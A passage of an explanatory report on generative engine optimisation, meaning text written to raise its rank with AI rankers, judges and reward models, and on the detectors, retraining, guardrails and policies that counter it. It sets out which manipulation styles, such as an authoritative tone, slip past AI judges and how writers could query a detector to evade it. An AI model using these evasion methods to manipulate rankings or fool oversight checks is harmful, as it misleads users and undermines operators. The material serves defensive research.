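The judge caught about three quarters of the rewrites that added quotations or statistics, but only a tenth of those that used an authoritative tone. This is probably because an expert quotation looks out of place in a short product description, while a confident tone is normal in advertising.

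AUROC, a summary statistic researchers often report, hides this weakness. It is the probability that a detector gives a random edited text a higher score than a random unedited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the rewrites combining several styles, AUROC was 0.91, yet the judge flagged only 31% of them at the chosen threshold. An operator has to pick one threshold, and should ask for the detection rate at that threshold.

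Yu and colleagues gave their judge a more specific task: scoring each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices. These are appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step reasoning towards a verdict. In practice, a listing is flagged if its highest score reaches about 0.8. One test listing, for a car engine hose, described trying several brands and criticised two rivals by name. It moved from tenth place to first, and the judge gave it 0.9 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.8 for attacks on competitors.

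This detector caught 90% of CORE's reasoning texts and 96% of its reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. For informational web pages, it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews, probably because an argument for such a page sounds less like a sales pitch. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks and also served as the judge, which may have made them easier to detect. A larger GPT model made the same decisions on 98.9% of a sample, but the researchers did not test a judge from another developer. They also have a commercial interest, because their lab's GEO platform, TopCited.ai, already uses the detector.

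The same judge rarely flagged several of the simpler rewrites. It caught 70% of those with invented quotations and 13% of those with invented citations, but only about 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those in an authoritative tone. It also flagged about 2% of the rewrites in each of the four harmless styles, so it rarely mistook ordinary editing for an attempt to raise the score.

The two judges detected 74% and 3% of the rewrites that used statistics. Yu and colleagues' stricter threshold explains part of the gap, but their judge also separated these rewrites from honest text less well across all thresholds. The difference in the questions the judges were asked probably matters more, because a made-up number can look like an attempt to influence a ranking without using any of the five persuasive devices. Both judges missed the authoritative tone, which suggests that the wording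 of one prompt isn't the only reason it is hard to detect.

Thresholds also transfer badly between types of content. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of unedited descriptions in four of their collections, it flagged 43% of those in the fifth. The fifth collection had only 30 products, so the exact figure is uncertain, but operators should still set a separate threshold for each type of content.

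### A classifier trained on before-and-after pairs

Operators can also train a classifier on examples of optimised and ordinary text. But the classifier may learn features that merely accompany optimisation, much as a reward model learns features that merely accompany quality. Chu and colleagues built a collection of 3,200 texts to test for this.

The researchers started with 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel. For each, they found a human-written page from before October 2022, when neither ChatGPT nor the term GEO existed. A language model polished the grammar and phrasing of each page, and also wrote a new article from a summary of it. This gave 1,200 texts that nobody had optimised, a third of them written by AI. The researchers then applied eight kinds of optimisation to the human and AI originals to produce another 2,000 texts. Two people did one of the eight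 kinds by hand. All the texts about a given question went into the same set, either training or test, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the subject.

The F1 score measures a detector's accuracy by combining the share of its flags that are correct with the share of optimised texts it catches. Most of the test texts were optimised, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.770. The best existing method, a simple classifier based on word counts, scored 0.880. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored 0.876, although its makers had not designed it for this task.

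Despite these respectable scores, Pangram and the word-count classifier both seem to have relied partly on AI authorship as a shortcut. The published error rates imply that Pangram wrongly flagged about 81% of the AI-written texts that nobody had optimised, but only 4% of the unoptimised texts that began as human writing. For the word-count classifier, the figures were about 63% and 7%. The general-purpose chatbots Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also uneven, each catching 99% of the texts with the most explicit manipulation but only 4% and 7%, respectively, of those that people had optimised by hand.

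To remove the shortcut, Chu and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of texts as well as on single texts. Let z be the classifier's score, with higher values meaning that optimisation is more likely. Training added two penalties:

- max(0, 2 − (z of the optimised version − z of the original))
- the absolute difference between z of the AI-polished version and z of the original

The first penalty is zero only when optimisation raises the score by at least 2, and the second is zero only when polishing leaves the score unchanged. Suppose the original scores −1, the optimised version 0.4 and the polished version −0.7. Optimisation raised the score by 1.4, which is 0.6 short of 2, so the first penalty is 0.6. Polishing raised it by 0.3, so the second penalty is 0.3. Both texts in a pair have the same original author, so the classifier can't tell them apart by authorship.

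Training the same model on these pairs raised its F1 from 0.862 to 0.944. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of authorship and optimisation rose from 72.5% to 88.3%. In a second test, on 281 new pages and an optimised version of each, the classifier caught 89% of the optimised versions and wrongly flagged three of the originals.

This is a large improvement, but the classifier still partly relies on the shortcut. Going by the published figures, the improved version flagged about 12% of the unoptimised AI-written texts, compared with just under 1% of the human-written ones. The second test could not reveal this because all of its originals were human-written.

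### How much of the web is optimised

Chu and colleagues then ran the classifier on pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real users' queries. They retrieved 10,095 usable pages in July 2026, about 72% of the addresses on their list. The classifier flagged 898 of them, or 8.90%. The rate was slightly higher for Gemini's sources (9.1%) than for Google's results (8.1%), and the difference remained when they weighted each query equally.

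The researchers call this an estimate, because nobody knows which of the live pages their publishers had really optimised. The remaining authorship bias makes it shakier than the narrow margin of error suggests. The share of pages flagged depends on both kinds of page:

share flagged = detection rate × share optimised + false-positive rate × share not optimised

If people wrote nearly all the unoptimised pages, the false-positive rate is about 1% and the true share of optimised pages is close to 9%. If AI wrote half of the unoptimised pages, the false-positive rate would be about 6%, based on the error rates from the first test, and only about 3% of the pages would be optimised. If AI wrote most of them, false positives alone could account for nearly all the flags. The estimate therefore needs an accompanying count of AI-written pages.

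The same problem affects the apparent growth over time. The classifier flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% of those from 2025 and 16.4% of those from 2026. AI-written pages probably also became more common over this period, which would raise the figures even if optimisation stayed constant. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable modification date. Chu and colleagues don't treat the rise as evidence that more publishers are optimising.

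The classifier flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages but none of 613 Wikipedia pages. Sellers have more reason to optimise than Wikipedia's editors do, but the classifier may also be reacting partly to sales language. The unoptimised human texts were articles rather than product listings, and Wikipedia was one of the 14 sites that supplied them.

The researchers also checked 6,663 citations on flagged pages and rated 69% as hard to verify, usually because the cited site had little editorial oversight. They didn't check the citations on unflagged pages, so it's unclear whether those pages cited stronger sources. If they did, that would support the argument that optimised pages displace better ones.

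### How many flags would be correct

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about half of the pages it flags when most pages were not written to raise a score. The example below combines the 8.9% prevalence in Chu and colleagues' web pages with the error rates from Nimase and colleagues' tests, which were mostly on product descriptions.

Of 10,000 pages, 890 are optimised and 9,110 are not. A detector that flags 60% of optimised text, as the AI judge did for one version of the query-based search, catches 534 of the 890. At a 6% false-positive rate, it also flags 547 unoptimised pages, so only about 49% of its 1,081 flags are correct. If publishers use an authoritative tone instead, and the detector catches only 10% of optimised pages, it flags 89 of them and the same 547 unoptimised pages, so about 14% of its flags are correct.

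Reducing false positives usually helps more than catching more manipulation. If a detector caught 60% of manipulated text and had a false-positive rate of 1.2%, about 83% of its flags would be correct. If it caught all manipulated text but its false-positive rate stayed at 6%, only 62% of its flags would be correct.

Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. In Chu and colleagues' second test, 98.8% of the flags were correct, but half of all the texts tested were optimised. If only 8.9% had been optimised, about 89% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. The share would be lower still on a site with many AI-written pages.

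How an operator can use a flag depends on this figure. If half the flags are wrong, they may still help choose pages for a person to review, but automatic removal would punish as many innocent publishers as guilty ones. Even a 1.2% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 12,000 listings in a catalogue of a million honest ones. Yu and colleagues therefore record which persuasive device triggered each flag, so a seller can see the reason and appeal.

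### What manipulation still earns after filtering

The detection rate counts every optimised text equally, although some gain many places and others none. *Residual gain* is the average rise in rank that manipulation still produces after a detector has removed what it flags. Nimase and colleagues calculated it by replacing each flagged edit with the original text, which reduced its gain to zero, and averaging the gains over all the edits. The table shows their normalised rank gains, where 1 means a move from last place to first. Using both filters together flagged 10% of unedited descriptions, so the results in the last column come with more harm to honest sellers.

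| Edit | No filter | AI judge | Keyword list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best string optimised on Llama's weights | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Query-based search, Llama writing | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Query-based search, Qwen writing | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
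| Rewrite with added statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Rewrite with a summary for AI readers | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The judge caught every optimised string, but this matters little because those strings hardly moved the ranking. It also caught 31% of the rewrites that used the combined styles, but these were mostly rewrites that had not worked. The flagged rewrites had gained roughly 0.05 on average, and those that passed had gained about 0.16. Removing the flagged ones therefore cut the average gain only from 0.125 to 0.108, whereas it would have fallen to about 0.086 if they had been typical. More than 90% of the products that these rewrites moved to first place got past the judge.

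Each filter caught edits that the other missed. The keyword list removed most of the gain from the combined styles, and the judge removed most of the gain from statistics.

Residual gain can also fall too far. If the original text deserved its rank, the edit should gain nothing, but many systems push a flagged page below where it started. Yu and colleagues move flagged listings to the bottom. Li and colleagues retrained a ranker on before-and-after pairs and gave the language model written advice about sources, which together cut the share of answers using rewritten pages from 50.3% to 6.2%. Each test had ten candidate pages, and the ranker passed five of them to the language model. An average honest page would therefore reach the model about half the time, and would presumably appear in far more than 6% of answers. A harsh penalty may deter manipulators, but it equally penalizes a publisher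 whose rewrite made the page clearer.

An operator should therefore report both the residual gain and the harm to honest pages. Yu and colleagues did this for part of their test and found that their detector pushed 0.6% of honest listings out of the top three.

### Writers who adapt to the detector

None of the optimisers in the benchmark had information about the judge, so the results probably overstate how well it would detect text from an optimiser that did. Just switching the language model that wrote the text cut the detection rate for the query-based search from 60% to 22%, and the text still raised the score by almost as much.

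Writers can also switch methods. Suppose a seller has been adding quotations and the operator introduces the AI judge. The seller's expected gain falls from 0.105 to 0.020. If the seller then switches to an authoritative tone, the expected gain rises to 0.078, about three quarters of what it was before the judge was introduced. When sellers can try several methods, the largest residual gain in each column of the table is a better measure than the average. The largest gain is 0.179 with no filter, 0.136 with the judge, 0.098 with the keyword list and 0.081 with both. The judge therefore removes only about a quarter of what a well-informed seller can gain, and the two filters together remove a little over half.

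Even a crude instruction to be subtle makes optimised text harder to detect. Chu and colleagues told language models to optimise pages while avoiding obvious signs of optimisation. Before they added the training on pairs, their classifier's detection rate fell from 92% to 82% for one kind of optimisation and from 94% to 85% for another.

Sometimes a writer can evade a detector only by making the text less effective. CORE's texts are long, so a length limit detected most of them, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Yu and colleagues shortened the texts until the listings were no longer than honest ones, and the length check then did no better than chance. But the shortened texts reached the top three in only 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full versions. A detector that is easy to evade may therefore still be worth having if evading it means giving up much of the gain. The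 persuasion judge did little to stop the shortened texts, 15% to 19% of which still reached the top three at its strict threshold.

A writer who can query the detector is a more serious threat. The query-based search could check each version of a text with a detector as well as the ranker, and keep only those that the detector passes. *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), by Huang, Cheng and Zeng, proposes similar software that looks for wording that raises a page's rank while making it seem less manipulative to readers. The software is meant to protect consumers' trust and keep the facts accurate, but a seller who cares about neither could use the same approach to evade detection. Nobody has yet tested these detectors against a writer who optimises fully against them.

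Withholding the reason for a flag is unfair to honest sellers, who need it to appeal, but dishonest sellers can use the same explanation to revise the text and try again. Limiting how often a seller can resubmit a listing would slow dishonest sellers without preventing honest ones from appealing, though it would also inconvenience sellers who update their prices every day.

Chu and colleagues suggest adding new before-and-after pairs to the training data as tactics change. An online shop can collect such pairs by keeping every version of its listings. If a listing rises several places in the ranking after an edit that changed neither the product nor its price, the shop can ask people whether the new version is more helpful. It would then have a pair from a real seller, with a human judgement of whether the listing deserved to rise.

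## Making a scorer harder to exploit

A detector doesn't change the scorer's preferences, so any text that gets past it still earns the full reward. The alternative is to change what earns a high score, starting in training, where most of the preferences come from.

### Training pairs that take credit away from a feature

Training on new pairs can weaken a preference for jargon that a reward model learned from its original training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with the five features they had audited. For jargon, they took pairs in which neither answer contained any, had GPT-4o add some to the losing answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. After further training on such pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. Their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

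The average covers mixed results. Disagreement fell by 23 percentage points for vague answers and 17 for jargon but, as a side effect, rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured answers and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had given structure and flattery no more weight than people did, and training on the new pairs made that weight too low.

The update rule for a simple scorer shows how this happens. Suppose the scorer gives bold headings a weight of 0.7, and it is trained on two texts that differ only in their headings, with the plain one labelled the winner. The scorer gives that result a probability of 33%, so the pair lowers the weight by 0.67 times the step size. Once the weight reaches zero, the scorer is neutral, but the same pair still lowers it by 0.5 times the step size, and the scorer starts to penalize headings. Labelling the pair a tie avoids this, because the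 update is then proportional to the gap between the scorer's prediction and 50%, which is 0.17 at first and zero once the scorer is neutral. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the winner was often better in other ways too, which reduces the excess update but doesn't eliminate it.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models and AI judges on a wider set of features, including citations, confident wording and emotional tone. GPT-4o wrote extra losing answers that contained subtle errors and made heavy use of one feature. They then tested the models on answer pairs from another dataset, before and after rewriting them to move a feature from the better answer to the worse one.

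Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model list the qualities that ought to matter, such as accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. They also took pairs of answers, attached an unrelated question, and labelled each pair a tie, because neither answer addresses the new question and a difference in style can't justify a preference. They did this without listing the suspect features.

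The table compares each method with ordinary training of the same base model. The figures are the share of pairs in which the model chose the better answer.

| Scorer | Ordinary inputs, before | Ordinary inputs, after | Manipulated inputs, before | Manipulated inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 79.8% | 77.2% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, reward model (Qwen2.5 7B) | 77.0% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 80.5% |
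| Zhou and colleagues, AI judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | 73.1% | 72.1% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, reward model (Gemma 2 9B) | 80.6% | 85.2% | 60.0% | 67.9% |

Zhou and colleagues' gains look much larger, but their models were more accurate on manipulated pairs than on ordinary ones. A scorer that ignored style would do about equally well on both. The models probably learned to treat the stylistic features as signs of a bad answer, which raises accuracy on a test where the worse answer nearly always has them. Operators should also test pairs where the better answer has the feature.

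Srivastava and colleagues' 8-point gain is probably the more trustworthy of the two. Their test used changes the model hadn't been trained on, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text, and accuracy on ordinary inputs rose as well. The reward model also did well under some optimisation. When it and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 judged the new model's pick better in 45% of cases and worse in 22%, and the rest were ties.

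Overcorrecting a scorer penalizes honest writers. For example, a recipe site that numbers its steps because cooks need the numbers would rank below one that doesn't. Labeling equally good pairs as ties and testing whether the scorer over-rewards or over-penalizes a feature reduce this risk, but they require more data.

Operators who buy a scorer instead of training one can still use these tests to choose. Zhou and colleagues found two reward models of the same size that were each right on about 83% of ordinary pairs. Manipulation overturned 23% of one model's correct choices and 11% of the other's.

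### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the developer searches for texts that fool the scorer and adds them to the training data with the correct label. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applied this to reward models and two kinds of ranker. One attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted as a success if the score went up. For the rankers that reorder search results, training on several attacks together cut the success rate from 21.1% to 0.32%. Ranking quality on ordinary searches improved slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4 on a 100-point scale.

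Attacks that swap one word at a time were harder to stop. When a language model proposed natural-looking substitutes, the attack still succeeded against the same rankers 92% of the time, down from 94%. But it took an average of 116 steps instead of 88, and each step tried up to 256 versions of the text. An average attack could therefore need up to about 30,000 scorings, far more than a seller could collect from a public shopping assistant, so the high success rate matters mainly if the ranker's weights leak.

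Protection against one attack often did not carry over to another. Rankers trained on word swaps remained about as vulnerable to inserted sentences. This is a serious limitation because the most effective text against language-model rankers is fluent persuasion, which Tamber and colleagues did not include. The closest evidence on fluent persuasion comes from the earlier test of a ranker retrained on before-and-after pairs, which probably penalized deserving pages too.

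A developer can also use a second model to find the weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by Bukharin and colleagues, describes training a language model to produce poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then adding those answers to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and language models trained with them were better. Tamber and colleagues found a similar but modest benefit. An AI judge preferred answers from a language model trained with the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons, and answers from one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%.

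Honest writers lose little from this kind of training if the attacks are things they would never write. Inserted sentences are a partial exception, since an honest page that briefly goes off topic may now score lower.

### Removing a feature from the scorer

A developer who finds a new trick on Monday may not want to wait for retraining. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit only the last layer of a reward model. That layer multiplies each number in the model's internal representation of a text by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers collected pairs in which the reward model had wrongly preferred an exploitative answer, and averaged the difference between the two representations. This gives a direction associated with the exploit. They then changed the weights w as follows:

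new w = w − α × (the part of w that lies along the exploited directions)

With α = 1, the score no longer depends on those directions at all.

Much of the test material came from law and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and a language model wrote flawed versions of equal length, for example by deleting necessary caveats. One reward model chose the version with the caveats only 21% of the time. In the published results, average accuracy on the targeted flaws across eight reward models rose from about 62% to 86% after the edit, though the paper's own summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Accuracy on other flaws stayed at about 80%. The edit used fewer than 160 training pairs and beat conventional training on the same pairs.

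For all eight models, the researchers chose an α above 1, from 1.1 to 2.5. An α of 1 cancels the preference, and a higher value turns it into a penalty. The penalty is a quarter as strong as the original preference at 1.25 and one and a half times as strong at 2.5. It improves accuracy in a test where the exploitative answer is always worse, but on real pages it would also lower the scores of honest writers who omit caveats because none are needed. Operators could start with α = 1 and raise it only if good texts that share the feature don't score lower as a result.

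In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that splits its representation of a text into two parts and calculates the score from only one. The other part is meant to hold features such as length, and training removes from it anything that would help predict which answer people preferred. A limit on how much information the scoring part can carry discourages it from keeping irrelevant detail. They report better accuracy on maths and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

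Preference data record which answers annotators chose, but not why. If annotators tended to choose answers with jargon, jargon helps predict their choices, so training may keep it in the part that determines the score. The design should work best against features only weakly linked to preferences. It is less likely to help with a bias that the annotators share, which would be as unfair to honest writers as before.

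After any of these repairs, the operator still needs to test the scorer on newly optimised text, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because the bias may have moved to another feature.

### Using the scores more carefully

An operator who can't retrain a scorer can still change how they use it. The easiest change is to shuffle the candidates, score them in several orders and average the results. Kong and colleagues found that order affected which of the six product pages in their LIVE-GEO test a model chose. When they reversed the order of the pages, with equal prices, DeepSeek chose the same winner for 73% of brands, Kimi for 51% and Claude for 44%. Each extra order requires another run, but writers don't have to do anything. Shuffling discards any information about relevance in the search engine's order, so an operator may want to add that back as a separate, limited term. Shuffling also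 doesn't remove an advantage that comes from wording.

Combining several scorers can help against exploits that rely on wording, provided the scorers differ. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues note that groups of reward models slowed exploitation in earlier studies but did not prevent it. This is to be expected if the models share training data and therefore errors. Scorers of different kinds do somewhat better. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), passages optimised to appear in search results reached the top ten 84.6% of the time. Adding a second ranker that reads the query and passage together cut this to 73.2%, and mixing keyword search with meaning-based search as well cut it to 67.3%. The second ranker added 100 to 200 milliseconds per search.

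LIVE-GEO shows both the benefit and the limit of using a panel of scorers. ChatGPT ranked pages written with the CORE method 1.74 out of six on average, while Claude ranked them 5.56. The average of the two is 3.65, slightly worse than the middle of the list, so CORE's advantage disappears. But pages written with the E-GEO method still beat the unedited page, averaging 2.44 against its 3.57, because both models rank them highly. A panel therefore counters text tuned to one scorer but still promotes text that suits both. It may also hurt honest specialists, since an unusual page has to rank well with more than one model.

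Operators can also strip bold text, emojis and headings before scoring, without changing the published page. This removes a known bias with almost no downside, although the scorer may no longer be able to read a comparison table. Length and tone are harder to remove. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists correcting for length and separating style from content among the open problems. Mechanical corrections are easy to get around, as the null model's success on AlpacaEval showed.

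A more drastic defense is to paraphrase or shorten every listing before ranking it. Yu and colleagues found that this blocked about as many CORE attacks as their detector did, but it pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for demoting only flagged listings. A platform that rewrites every listing also can't tell which seller manipulated the ranking.

### Checking numbers against a record

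None of these measures tests whether a page is true. An online shop can check some claims because it has the product's specifications. Before publishing the LIVE-GEO pages, Kong and colleagues had a classification model compare the numbers in each rewritten description with the specifications. It flagged 86 of 400 descriptions, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics. That method's instructions allowed hypothetical data, so the language model had invented figures such as an 18% improvement in heat retention. The other six flagged descriptions came from the remaining four methods, including one from CORE.

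The check was fairly accurate. On 194 cases from existing fact-checking datasets, it agreed with the reference answer 90.7% of the time, missing 13 unsupported claims and wrongly flagging five supported ones. It also agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on all 50 descriptions they examined, but the ten unsupported descriptions all came from the statistics method and were probably easy to spot.

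Kong and colleagues then recalculated the rankings with flagged products moved below the others. Pages with added statistics never came first again and almost always came last, but the change mostly helped sellers who used other kinds of manipulation. On ChatGPT, with equal prices, pages with added statistics had won for six of the 80 brands. Three of those wins went to CORE, whose first-place rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3%, and three to E-GEO. The unedited pages won none before or after the change, although their average place improved from 5.86 to 4.81.

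An honest seller is wrongly flagged if the specifications omit a true figure the seller cites, such as a new laboratory test result. Flagged sellers need a way to submit evidence, and the platform needs someone to read it. A search engine has a harder task than a shop because most web pages have no trusted record to check against.

### Filtering false claims out of AI answers

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested defences for that harder setting. Each search query came with five web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of them in two ways. Both versions used the same optimisation techniques, but one kept the facts and the other repeated a false claim in at least three places, supported by made-up authorities and citations. After quality checks and human review, 247 queries remained. Three language models then answered each query using passages from the five pages. An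 AI judge gave the attack full marks if the answer stated the false claim outright, and half marks if it hedged or also gave the truth.

Without a defence, the attacks scored an average of 55.7%. The table shows what four defences did to that figure.

| Defence | Attack success | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | −3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | −5.7% |
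| NeMo Self-Check (Nvidia), two models only | 51.1% | −9.1% |
| C-GEO Guard, built for this task | 29.2% | −47.6% |

The often-quoted result that off-the-shelf guardrails cut distortion by at most 5.7% excludes NeMo, because NeMo refused 98.4% of ordinary queries on the third model. Granite Guardian's small effect could be due to chance.

None of these guardrails checked whether the retrieved passages were true. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard detect harmful content, and a false claim about a product or a historical date contains none. NeMo checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and here one of the passages contained the false claim. Filtering can also make the outcome worse. On Llama 4, Granite Guardian did so for 74 queries and improved the outcome for 57. Zheng and colleagues attribute the harm to the removal of accurate passages that had contradicted the false claim.

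C-GEO Guard is a small model trained to separate distorting rewrites from faithful ones and from ordinary text. It was trained with the same rewriting model and template used in the main test, so that test probably overstates its performance. The relative reduction was even larger, at 60.4%, when GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks from the same instructions, but it dropped to 32.0% with an independently written template. The researchers did not test writers who know about the guard and try to evade it.

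The guard wrongly blocked 2.3% of passages from unedited pages. Each answer drew on about 11 passages, so if errors are independent, roughly one ordinary query in four would lose at least one legitimate passage. Readers would barely notice, since the accuracy of the answers did not fall on average, but the publisher of the missing passage would lose a citation and probably never learn why. The guard blocked passages from faithful optimised pages at about the same rate, 2.2%. This is fair to honest optimisers, but it also means the guard does not stop accurate pages padded with whatever the engine over-rewards.

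When an operator can't check a claim, it can give more weight to sources with a good record. This should help against throwaway accounts, and DeepSeek's reported caution about accounts without news credentials may be an example. A record takes time to build but can be bought or rented, as when Chinese GEO sellers pay news websites to carry their articles. The weighting also puts new and small publishers at a disadvantage because they have no record yet. An operator can reduce this disadvantage by occasionally showing new sources so they can earn a record, but manipulators can also use this to get their content shown.

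### Choosing features that are hard to fake

A source's record is useful partly because a bad source can't easily build a good record. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, formalizes this idea as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and each candidate then decides whether to change its features, weighing the effort and expense of the change against the benefit of acceptance. The rule's accuracy is the share of candidates it sorts correctly after they have responded, where the correct decision depends on their original features. A rule should therefore be tested on the inputs people will submit once they know it, rather than on earlier inputs.

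Suppose a shop wants to promote good kettles. It has 50 good ones and 50 bad ones, and promotion is worth $100 to each seller. In past data, 45 of the good kettles and five of the bad ones have detailed statistics in their listings, while 35 of the good kettles and five of the bad ones have a certificate from an independent laboratory. Promoting the kettles with statistics would have sorted 90 of the 100 correctly, and promoting those with certificates would have sorted 80 correctly.

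Now suppose the shop announces its rule. If the rule rewards statistics, every seller adds them, because doing so costs only a dollar. The shop then promotes all 100 kettles and is right about 50. A certificate costs $60 for a good kettle, which only has to pass the test, and $300 for a bad one, because the seller must redesign the kettle or bribe somebody. Sellers therefore get certificates for the 15 good kettles that lacked them, and 45 bad kettles remain uncertified. The certificate rule now sorts 95 kettles correctly, although it looked less accurate on the old data.

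This works because faking the feature costs more than promotion is worth, while earning it honestly costs less. If a certificate instead cost $60 for every kettle, all the sellers would buy one, the rule would be right about 50 kettles, and honest sellers would be poorer. The rule could also fail if promotion became worth $400, because sellers of bad kettles would then be willing to pay $300.

Even the better rule costs honest sellers money. In the example, 15 of them spend $900 in total to prove something that was already true. A small seller for whom promotion is worth only $50 would not pay, and would lose its place despite having a good kettle. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that, in their model, whenever a decision-maker gains by making its rule more robust to gaming, the rule also becomes more burdensome for qualified people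 to meet.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute near-optimal scoring rules under some assumptions about how much effort or money it takes people to change what is scored, but showed that the general problem is computationally hard. Operators also rarely know these amounts precisely. A simpler approach is to rely less on anything a language model can add to a page in seconds, and more on evidence the writer does not control. A shop can use return rates and verified purchases, an employer can set a short work test, and a conference can ask for code that reproduces the results. These checks take honest people time or money, so they make most sense for high-stakes decisions.

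### Spam policies and the law

Penalties also make manipulation riskier. Google can demote pages or remove them from search under its spam policies, which have explicitly covered its AI answers since May 2026. In March 2024 it added bans on mass-produced pages, on buying expired domains for their reputation, and on renting out a trusted site's reputation to unrelated content. It later said that its changes that spring had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This is some evidence of enforcement, although Google chose and calculated the measure itself.

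Some news publishers complained that Google's ban on renting out a reputation demoted legitimate business, since they earn money from coupon pages and product reviews that partners produce for them. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the policy treats publishers unfairly. A rule that depends on a page's purpose will sometimes penalize honest firms, so an operator who adopts one needs a working appeals process.

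In China, the March 2026 broadcast about the imaginary wristband made the trade in AI recommendations a public issue. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, already in force, could apply because it forbids false or misleading promotion and organising fake reviews to help another business. Fines can reach 2 million yuan in serious cases. The best evidence of a deterrent effect is the change in sellers' promises that the Beijing Youth Daily found by June. The change suggests sellers feared being held responsible, but it doesn't show how many firms regulators have punished.

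In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also forbids companies from passing off review sites they control as independent. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. Firms that praise one another on their own blogs may fall outside the ban on disguised review sites, though general rules against deceptive advertising could still apply. The main burden for honest businesses is keeping track of who wrote each review and whether anyone paid for it.

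Both countries' rules target deception, so they don't reach accurate padding.

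## Whether rankings drift from quality as writers adapt

A ranking may become a worse guide to quality even if the search engine or shop leaves its scorer unchanged for months. Publishers see which pages rank well and imitate them, so a feature that once marked good pages can spread to poor ones. Tests that measure the gain from a single round of edits can't show this decline.

### Twenty rounds of imitating the winners

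Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated the process with documents from Puerto and colleagues' benchmark. They used six domains, with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query. Each round went as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query in five shuffled orders, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. A program measured 25 features of each document, such as its length, its density of citations and its similarity to the query. A simple statistical model then picked the five features that best separated the top 10% of documents from the rest. The winners' average on those five became the target.
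3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote a random 29% or so of the losing documents towards the target, with instructions to preserve the facts. The winners stayed as they were.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, at the start and after every fifth round. The ranker, the writer and the judge came from different developers, so no model judged its own writing.

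The main result is the correlation between how closely a document matched the winners' five features and how highly the judge rated its quality. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. The table also shows the average quality score and the average similarity between documents answering the same query.

| Domain | Correlation, start | Correlation, round 20 | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 | Similarity, start | Similarity, round 20 |
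|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop products | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.334 | 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.406 | 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.517 | 0.524 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.626 | 0.628 |

The correlation between how much a document looked like a winner and how good it was fell in all six domains, by between 0.018 and 0.107, with an average fall of 0.068. Quality hardly changed in news and debates, rose for shop products and fell noticeably only for books. The documents did not become much more alike.

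Invented facts explain little of this, since another model checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found fabrication in 3.4%. The ranking also affected visibility. When the ranker wrote answers from the same documents, the documents it cited had ranked above those it didn't cite in about 85% of comparisons.

### How large the effect is

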